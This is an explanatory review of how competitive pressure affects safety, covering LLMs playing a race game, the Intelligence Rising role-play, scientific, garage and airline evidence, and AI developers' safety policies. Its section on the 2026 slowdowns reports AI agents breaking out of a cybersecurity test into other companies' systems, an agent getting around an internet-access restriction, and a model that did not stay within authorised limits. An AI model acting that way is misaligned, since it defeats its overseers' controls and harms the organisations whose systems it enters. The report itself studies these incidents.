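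Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but it did not behave like a typical person. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but one of the weakest predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's.

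The models also responded differently to the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at all three levels. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 72 per cent of the time when it was 60, and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90. Since its overall rate was one-third, it probably chose Safe at 60 per cent as well. Two identical players would earn the most by choosing this way, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones at 10 per cent and much less at the higher levels. The results do not show that Claude Opus 5 worked this out, or that it would choose Safe as often against a different opponent.

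Play varied much more between people than between games by the same model. A computer program sorted all the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and every pattern occurred among the human players. Three mostly Safe patterns covered 95 per cent of the games by GPT-5-nano, and two covered all of those by Claude Opus 5. Many companies relying on the same model for strategic advice might therefore make more similar decisions than the same number of people would. Depending on the model, this could make restraint easier or lead all the companies to race.

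A sentence in the instructions could greatly change a model's choices. Pham and colleagues told five of the seven models that the executive they represented had a certain attitude to risk, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest increased these models' Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. Among people, differences in measured taste for gambling made almost no difference to their choices, but the comparison is uneven because nobody told the human players to act on that taste. The result is better evidence of how readily the models follow instructions than of any preference of their own.

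The researchers also ran races with three, four and five copies of two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16 per cent with three players to 27 per cent with four, then fell to 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the number of players, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

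A model can produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the race. To check for this, Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 685 questions. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right entry in the table of payoffs. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time, updated it after a move 22 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time.

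Qwen's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. In one test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the same race in several stories. The story changed the model's choices by as much as 34 percentage points over a whole race when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. A player who understood the rules would have had no reason to treat the two letter assignments differently.

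Qwen was not one of the seven models compared with people, and it is much less capable than Claude Opus 5, so its errors do not show that the seven lost track of the race. However, the errors suggest a limit on the study's evidence: a model's choices alone cannot establish whether it is being strategic, and the study does not report the same detailed test for the seven. The study's results are best read as a record of what certain models did with certain instructions.

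### Playing out a race around a table

The players in these experiments could not talk, spy, merge, appeal to a government or threaten each other. Role-play exercises allow all of this but leave the researcher with much less control. In one of them, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies over several imagined years of AI development.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three people who ran the exercise learned from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually took part, two playing states such as the United States and China and two playing companies such as Google or Baidu. In each turn, every team secretly chose up to two policy actions, which could be almost anything, and decided how to spend its research effort. A facilitator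 then announced what happened, though teams could keep some actions hidden from the others.

Five games had 20 to 60 players each and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about the risks of AI. The rest had 4 to 20 players, most often 8 to 12. The total was therefore probably between 400 and 750, counting people again if they played twice. Players included students, academics, insurers and staff of think tanks and AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

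Companies in the game usually ended up racing each other. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Espionage and cyberattacks were common, including the theft of trained models. Several teams often reached the game's most advanced level of AI at about the same time, leaving no single winner.

Races also tended to pull companies into blocs with their own governments. The losing bloc then often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced system. In the experiments and most formal models, a competitor that falls behind can speed up or cut safety but cannot attack the leader. If such attacks are realistic, a large lead may be less secure than those models imply, and a commercial race can become an arms race in the strict sense, as Joy feared.

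Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but players had trouble trusting one another and often lied. Government teams tended to react late. Interruptions to the computer chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

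It is hard to tell how much of this came from the players. The designers built Intelligence Rising around race-like conditions, and later versions gave each team its own way to win, as well as ways for everyone to lose. Players who competed were therefore partly following the rules. The facilitators also had to decide on the spot whether an attack succeeded, whether a government could take over a company and how safe a new system was. Agreements might fail more often in games run by a facilitator who believed they were fragile.

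The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and interpreted the results. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks and shared lessons with each other, so their impressions are not independent. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and, for about a quarter of the games, on reports written for clients. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. A fourth co-author, who had not run any games, led the discussion in which the three compared their recollections.

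The list of recurring events is therefore more useful for identifying what could happen than for estimating how often it would. Over four years of games, players committed thefts, secretly broke agreements and attacked the leader, and anyone drafting an agreement can ask whether it would survive such actions. To find out how much the game itself encourages racing, the organisers could run the same scenario with different victory conditions and with facilitators who did not help design it.

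## Measured effects of competition in other fields

People in laboratory races play for stakes of a few pounds. In established professions and industries, people risk their careers and businesses, and some of these fields have records detailed enough to compare people under strong competition with others who do the same work under less. But nobody assigns competition at random. Rivals gather where the rewards are large, and those projects or markets may differ in other ways too.

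### Racing to publish protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays, and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Improving the crystal or the model takes time, and the scientist decides when the result is good enough. During that time, another laboratory may publish the same protein's structure first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lose such a race receive 21 per cent fewer citations.

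The field suits the question because it has objective measures of quality. Nearly every structure goes into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientist set aside, and how many of the model's angles are implausible. Hill and Stein combined these measures into an index for 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure of each.

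They also estimated each project's potential, meaning how many citations a scientist could have expected before starting, using information such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. A project at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6 per cent chance of ending in a recorded race, in which a second team had already submitted the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure came out. The chance was 3.8 percentage points higher for a project at the 90th percentile.

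Promising projects also took less time and had lower quality. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The same scientist also tended to do worse work on her promising projects than on her others, so the gap wasn't mainly due to careless scientists choosing the promising projects.

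Another comparison uses structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to care about being first. If difficulty alone explained the gap, it should be equally large in both kinds of laboratory.

| Promising projects compared with unpromising ones | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
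|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from X-ray data to submission** | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| **Quality, in standard deviations** | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

On this reading, competition accounts for about 60 per cent of the quality gap. The true share could be higher, because scientists in the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. It could be lower if the important proteins that ordinary laboratories choose are harder in ways that size does not capture.

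A simpler test seems to contradict this result. Structures from recorded races were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein point out that a recorded race is a poor measure of the pressure scientists felt. Scientists usually can't see whether they have a rival, so they may hurry for fear of one who doesn't exist, or take their time and discover a real one too late.

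To measure the effect of feared competition more directly, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are more useful in medicine and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, but were no more complex on average. The quality of their structures was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. If the difference in races explained this whole gap, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausible. Either recorded races capture only a small part of the competitive pressure or human proteins differ in some other way, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

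Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several sciences that randomly varied how competitive an imagined project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports a causal effect, although the experiment measured only what researchers said they would do.

By one common standard, about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not sharp enough for designing drugs, so the lost quality matters in practice. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Because later teams could correct the hasty work, the main long-run harm was wasted effort.

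### Garages that compete to pass cars

Hurry lowers the quality of scientists' work in structural biology. Vehicle inspection has a different problem, because customers may want a lax inspection. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

New York State requires vehicle emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. It also fixes the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. Owners want their cars to pass, because a failure may mean an expensive repair and the resulting improvement in the air is too small for them to notice. Garages want to keep these owners as customers, because their future repairs are worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same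 garage the next year. A strict garage therefore risks losing customers if there is another garage nearby, and the risk is greater the more lenient it expects that garage to be.

A mechanic can help a faulty car pass the official test by erasing the faults stored in its computer. The computer then has to repeat a series of self-checks while someone drives the car. The test allows a few of these checks to be incomplete, so the car can sometimes pass before the fault shows up again.

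Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting other garages within 0.2 miles. They adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and neighbourhood of the test. Each additional garage raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed, that increase equals about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competing garage seems to have had about three times that effect.

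A change in the rules provides the strongest evidence that the higher pass rates reflect cheating rather than an innocent cause, such as better-maintained cars in crowded districts. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete self-checks, but cars from 2001 onwards could pass with only one, which made cheating harder. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Competition also had little effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

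The researchers also looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional garage nearby, so something other than competition must affect pass rates in areas with many garages. If this unknown factor affects ordinary garages in the same way, the main estimate understates the effect of competition, but the factor also makes these 442 garages a less reliable comparison group. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove causation, since garages choose where to open.

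Each neighbour raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage, so the paper describes new garages as leading the race to the bottom. But new garages with no neighbours had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established ones. On these figures, a new garage was more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five neighbours, and the average garage had fewer than two.

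Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 undeserved passes over four years. That is a tiny share of all tests, but the dirtiest 1 per cent of cars produce about a fifth of all emissions.

Bennett and colleagues cite research in which bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market, and in which competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the queue. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more emissions cheating by carmakers where competition was fiercer, as measured by each company's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from.

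### Shelves and aeroplanes

Customers also punish bad quality when they can see it. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers kept more in stock when they faced more competition. A shopper notices an empty shelf at once and can go to another shop. However, other studies of factories and retailers found that they kept less in stock when they faced more competition.

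Airline safety is a harder case because passengers bear much of the harm from a crash but can't inspect the engines. Rose recalls that after the US government deregulated airlines in 1978 and stopped controlling fares and routes, people feared that airlines competing on price might cut whatever passengers could not easily observe.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its profit margin the year before, so the cost of those accidents could not explain a low margin. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, experience, international routes and changes over time. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly the smaller ones.

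Rose measured profits, not competition, and profits can fall for many other reasons, such as a recession. Her result would support the fear about deregulation if competition had lowered profits and airlines had then spent less on safety. She states that her result is not an argument for or against deregulation.

Accident figures from before and after deregulation are more reassuring. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 a year after. Better aircraft could explain that fall, so it does not show that competition made flying safer. The article also describes a statistical study of the years 1964 to 1986 that found no harmful effect.

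Later research also complicates the link with profits. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes researcher Madsen's analysis of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. Perhaps airlines are most tempted by small savings when those savings could decide whether they meet their goal.

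The disagreement partly reflects how rare accidents are. Suppose that one group of airlines has *n* fatal accidents and an equally large group has 20 per cent more. If accidents occur independently, random variation in the gap has a standard deviation of √(2.2*n*). For the gap to be twice that,

0.2*n* ≥ 2√(2.2*n*), which gives *n* ≥ 220.

The airlines in Rose's sample each averaged 0.165 fatal accidents a year. At that rate, detecting a difference between two groups of airlines would take about 1,300 airline-years of data for each group, but 35 airlines over 30 years provide at most 1,050 for both groups together. Rose therefore concentrated on all accidents, fatal or not, which were about eight times as common. A study that finds no effect on fatal accidents may have too few of them to detect one.

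### When competition makes a firm more careful

A calculation shows why competition leads shops to keep their shelves stocked but leads vehicle inspectors to pass polluting cars. Suppose a firm is considering a precaution that would prevent an expected harm of *H* per customer. The customer herself would suffer a share *b* of that harm, and she recognises a fraction *v* of her share when she chooses a firm. The precaution also places a burden of *g* on her in money, delay or inconvenience. It therefore makes the firm more attractive to her by *vbH* − *g*.

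For each dollar of extra attractiveness, the firm gains η customers, who bring a profit of *m* each. The precaution itself costs *c*. It also saves the firm a later loss *L*, from lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. That loss counts for only a fraction δ today, because it lies in the future and the firm may have closed by then. The firm gains from the precaution if

η*m*(*vbH* − *g*) + δ*L* > *c*.

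If competition makes it easier for customers to switch, η rises, which encourages the precaution when *vbH* is greater than *g* and discourages it when *vbH* is smaller. Competition therefore favours safety when customers see the danger and would suffer enough of the harm themselves to accept the drawbacks of avoiding it.

For a full shelf, *v* and *b* are close to 1 and *g* is close to zero. For a clean exhaust, suppose a dirty car does $5,000 of harm, spread evenly over a million people. The owner's share is half a cent, while the repair may cost her hundreds of dollars. Even perfect information about pollution would not make her prefer a strict garage. For air travel, *b* is large but *v* may be small, so the effect could be good or bad. Insurers and regulators can help by noticing dangers that passengers miss and making the airline pay for them.

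Among scientists, competition mainly raises *g*. Colleagues give more credit to whoever publishes first, so a scientist who spends another month on careful work risks losing more credit when a rival may be close.

The timing of a penalty matters through δ. In New York, 40 per cent of new garages closed within a year and another 34 per cent in the year after, so a penalty that took two years to arrive would reach only about a quarter of them. Competition that threatens a firm's survival can therefore make liability a weaker deterrent. It may also lower *m*, which would give the firm less reason to please each customer, whether she wants safety or leniency.

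### How far this applies to AI

Competition should push AI developers to prevent failures that hurt their own customers, but it gives them little reason to reduce a small risk of worldwide disaster. A customer who switches to a safer system bears all the inconvenience and gets a tiny share of the benefit.

Liability only partly corrects this, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to order payment.

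A danger that has never caused harm is also hard to detect, because there is no record of past cases. Airlines, by contrast, had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s, enough for insurers and regulators to learn from. If each release of a new AI system carried a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 100 releases without one (0.97 to the power of 100). This calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, but a safe record with weaker systems may be weak evidence about stronger ones.

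Less serious failures can help fill the gap. In Rose's data, incidents that were hazardous but caused no serious harm were almost 30 times as common as accidents, but she warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones do. Incident reports from AI developers could be misleading for the same reason. They would also be useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe only if its causes resembled those of smaller failures.

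The structural biology results apply most directly to the researchers who build AI systems, since they also gain from being first. If they respond as the biologists did, they will rush their most important projects the most, and fear of a rival will be enough to make them do so. Other laboratories could repeat a poor protein experiment at a known price, but an irreversible AI accident would leave no chance to redo the work.

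Outside evaluators that test AI systems for safety are the closest counterpart to the garages. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that gives bad results may lose business to a more lenient one, while the public bears most of the danger. New York's rule for newer cars is somewhat encouraging, because competition had almost no effect on results where the test was harder to manipulate. But that test checked for known faults in a familiar machine. An AI evaluator may have to look for a fault that nobody has seen before. If it finds nothing, neither its client nor the public can easily tell whether the system was safe or the evaluator did not look hard enough.

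## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Several publish rules about how much risk they will accept. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written down how rivals' behaviour might change what they do, a kind of record that few industries leave.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

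OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level, meaning the model significantly increases an existing danger. If a model reaches the "Critical" level by creating a new kind of danger, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

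OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously, then judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's reason was that a careless release elsewhere could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out this clause.

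The reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever model gives it, so OpenAI's refusal prevents little if a rival's model is equally capable and has no safeguards. The reasoning is much weaker for unintended harm, because a second unsafe system can cause its own accident whatever the first one does, but OpenAI did not limit the clause to misuse.

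The effect of OpenAI's rule depends heavily on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. If five developers had the same rule and each in turn accepted a 10 per cent increase in the existing risk, the total would rise by 61 per cent. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the careless rival, but it could keep that promise while moving most of the way towards the rival's standard.

OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary release decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, it considers, among other things, the risk already present from other companies' models. OpenAI attached none of the clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without any public announcement. Outsiders would know if OpenAI used the clause itself, provided it kept its word. The clause shows that OpenAI was willing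 to consider weaker safeguards because of a rival, but not that it has ever adopted them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

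Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies could no longer study safety properly. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic thus changed its rule because of what rivals might do, much as the structural biologists hurried for fear of competitors they couldn't see.

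New commitments that depend on competitors replaced part of the old one.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model like its own** | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence that all those with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk** | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
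| **Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second row is the strategy of a careful player in a coordination game, who holds back if the others do. But Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be 66 per cent. These commitments do not oblige Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and the safety of one is doubtful. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

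Competition was one of several reasons for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example was security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". The thresholds would have been ambiguous and the security unattainable even without rivals, but Anthropic could then have waited for better tests and better security while losing much less. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company more bluntly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

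Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Write *a* for the risk from a company's own systems if it continues, *R* for the risk from everyone else's systems if it continues, and *R*′ for the risk from everyone else's if it pauses. When these risks are small, a pause makes the world less safe only if

*R*′ − *R* > *a*.

Suppose that Anthropic's systems carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and everyone else's carried 10 per cent. A pause by Anthropic would raise the total risk only if it pushed the others' risk above 12 per cent. That could happen if they relied on Anthropic's safety research or followed its example. But their risk could also fall, because a company without a competitor close behind can slow down, as rivals do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. The introduction to Anthropic's policy contains no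 estimate of either effect. Any developer that believes it is the most careful can use the same argument against pausing, although only one of them can be the most careful.

The old promise had apparently never been much of a burden for Anthropic, which introduced its stricter "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 and describes the cost as reasonable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi objected to the loss of hard commitments but thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them silently later. The earlier policy is also some evidence that rivals can improve each other's behaviour. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

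### Time to test

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. In the framework, OpenAI explained that it was changing its methods because it could now improve and release models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with slower, deeper studies to check their results.

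Testing can get shorter without getting worse, since a computer can get through in an hour a set of questions that once took people a week. But some tests can't be sped up this way, because finding out whether a chatbot helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work requires letting beginners do the work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If a trial takes six months and a company releases a model every three, the results will be about two models out of date.

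OpenAI allowed itself to skip the slower studies. Its advisory group can ask for them, and the company promised to use outside testers for models that seem to need deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing six months of improvements to accumulate between full assessments instead of three. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. That argument is reasonable, but the longer interval also suits a company trying to move quickly.

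These changes fit the view that competition cuts into testing, but a company with no rivals might make them too. If methods improve quickly, a monopolist would also have new models to release every few months and would have to wait for laboratory tests involving beginners. To blame competition for a missed test, one would need to know that the company could have waited and that it didn't because of a rival.

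### What two chief executives said at Davos

In January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both talked about slowing down at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Fudenberg and Koh introduce their model of stopping with these remarks, but they combine answers from two separate events. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports the two events separately.

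Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes from a newsletter. A year earlier, he had told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe.

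At the other event, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was not asked about a pause, agreed that a slightly slower pace would be better for the world. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

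Amodei thus blamed rivalry between states and played down rivalry between companies. A month later, his company cited the behaviour of AI developers in general when it dropped its promise to pause. Both explanations can be true, since some of those developers are Chinese, but they suggest different remedies.

Neither man's remarks show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, since an executive could sincerely favour a pause for everyone in either. Chang could have distinguished between the two by asking Hassabis what he would do if all the others had stopped and could not see whether he had. His answer to the question she did ask committed him to nothing unless every other company agreed first.

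### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of model training. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself.

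Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic did understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If he is right, concern about the danger can make a company go faster, because people who fear an accident and trust only their own company to prevent it have a strong reason to want that company to be first.

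Coxon gives weaker evidence about how developers have behaved than about their motives. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also warned that people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. According to the same article, Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

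Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, training models, so he may not have seen how the company decided what to release. But he left two months before he would have received any shares, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company or speaking for money. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's agreement is more credible because he still worked there and was criticising his own employer.

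Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reports. Such testimony comes mainly from people alarmed enough to speak out, while colleagues who think the precautions are adequate have little reason to say so. It shows that some well-placed people believe rivalry is driving the pace, but not how many of their colleagues agree or what the companies would do if the rivalry ended.

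### The slowdowns of 2026

Several AI developers stopped to fix a safety problem in the late summer of 2026, so competition can still leave developers a choice.

OpenAI slowed its model training in August, after its AI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems, and early results had suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations.

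Anthropic had meanwhile found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. It reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. In mid-September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

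OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents. OpenAI set no fixed length for the pause and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

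These decisions show that a company in a race can hold back. They are weaker evidence that developers will hold back when it is expensive. The August pause lasted two weeks, and a company that accepts that delay might refuse one of six months. OpenAI and Anthropic also acted after their own systems had misbehaved in ways that outsiders noticed. A company whose agents break into other people's computers could face lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, so it would have reasons to stop even if it cared only about profit. A small chance of a disaster that has never happened creates much less of that pressure.

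OpenAI's August slowdown also roughly followed its written rules. Its 2025 framework promised a halt at the Critical level until adequate safeguards had been specified, and OpenAI slowed down on preliminary evidence, before it had concluded that Astra was at that level. For at least a few weeks, OpenAI seems to have kept to a rule it wrote when the danger was still remote, even with a valuable product at stake.

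Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists other explanations that cynics might give for the August slowdown: the companies wanted to cut spending before going public, had run out of computing power, or hoped for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He thinks the companies may also have been frightened by what they saw.

The shortage of computing power is a plausible contributing cause. Hassabis told the news outlet Semafor, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that companies have to divide their computers between training new models and serving customers, and that memory chips were scarce. But a shortage does not explain why OpenAI would stop testing and tool use as well. The share sales could be a reason to call for restraint or a reason to avoid doing so. Martin, of the American think tank the Council on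 Foreign Relations, points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of several companies called for a slower pace. He also notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said safety concerns would delay his company's own share sale. That would be an odd choice if his caution were only a way to sell shares.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to show how they might fail, but that the situation was now totally different. He still had rivals, but by his account the evidence of danger had changed. This fits the stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin*, in which a higher estimate of the hazard leads a firm to stop earlier even if its competitor is just as close.

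### Other reasons to hurry

A developer with no rivals would still have reasons to move fast. Amodei said at Davos that more capable models bring in more money, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. A monopolist would also want that growth. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, even a firm whose rival never advances keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the danger.

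Belief in AI's benefits has a similar effect. Amodei expects AI to help cure cancer and eradicate tropical diseases, and anyone who believes that will think each year of delay means more deaths. Hassabis said he had worked on AI for more than 20 years because he wanted the ultimate tool for understanding the universe, an ambition he traced to his childhood. He had started DeepMind about 15 years before he said this, so he entered the field out of curiosity well before the present competition.

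The influence of investors is harder to separate from that of competition. Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Shareholders would want fast growth even from a monopolist, but they have more reason to demand speed if they think most of the value will go to the leading company. Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will. That belief makes sense only if other people might invent it, so a developer with no rivals would have no reason to hold it.

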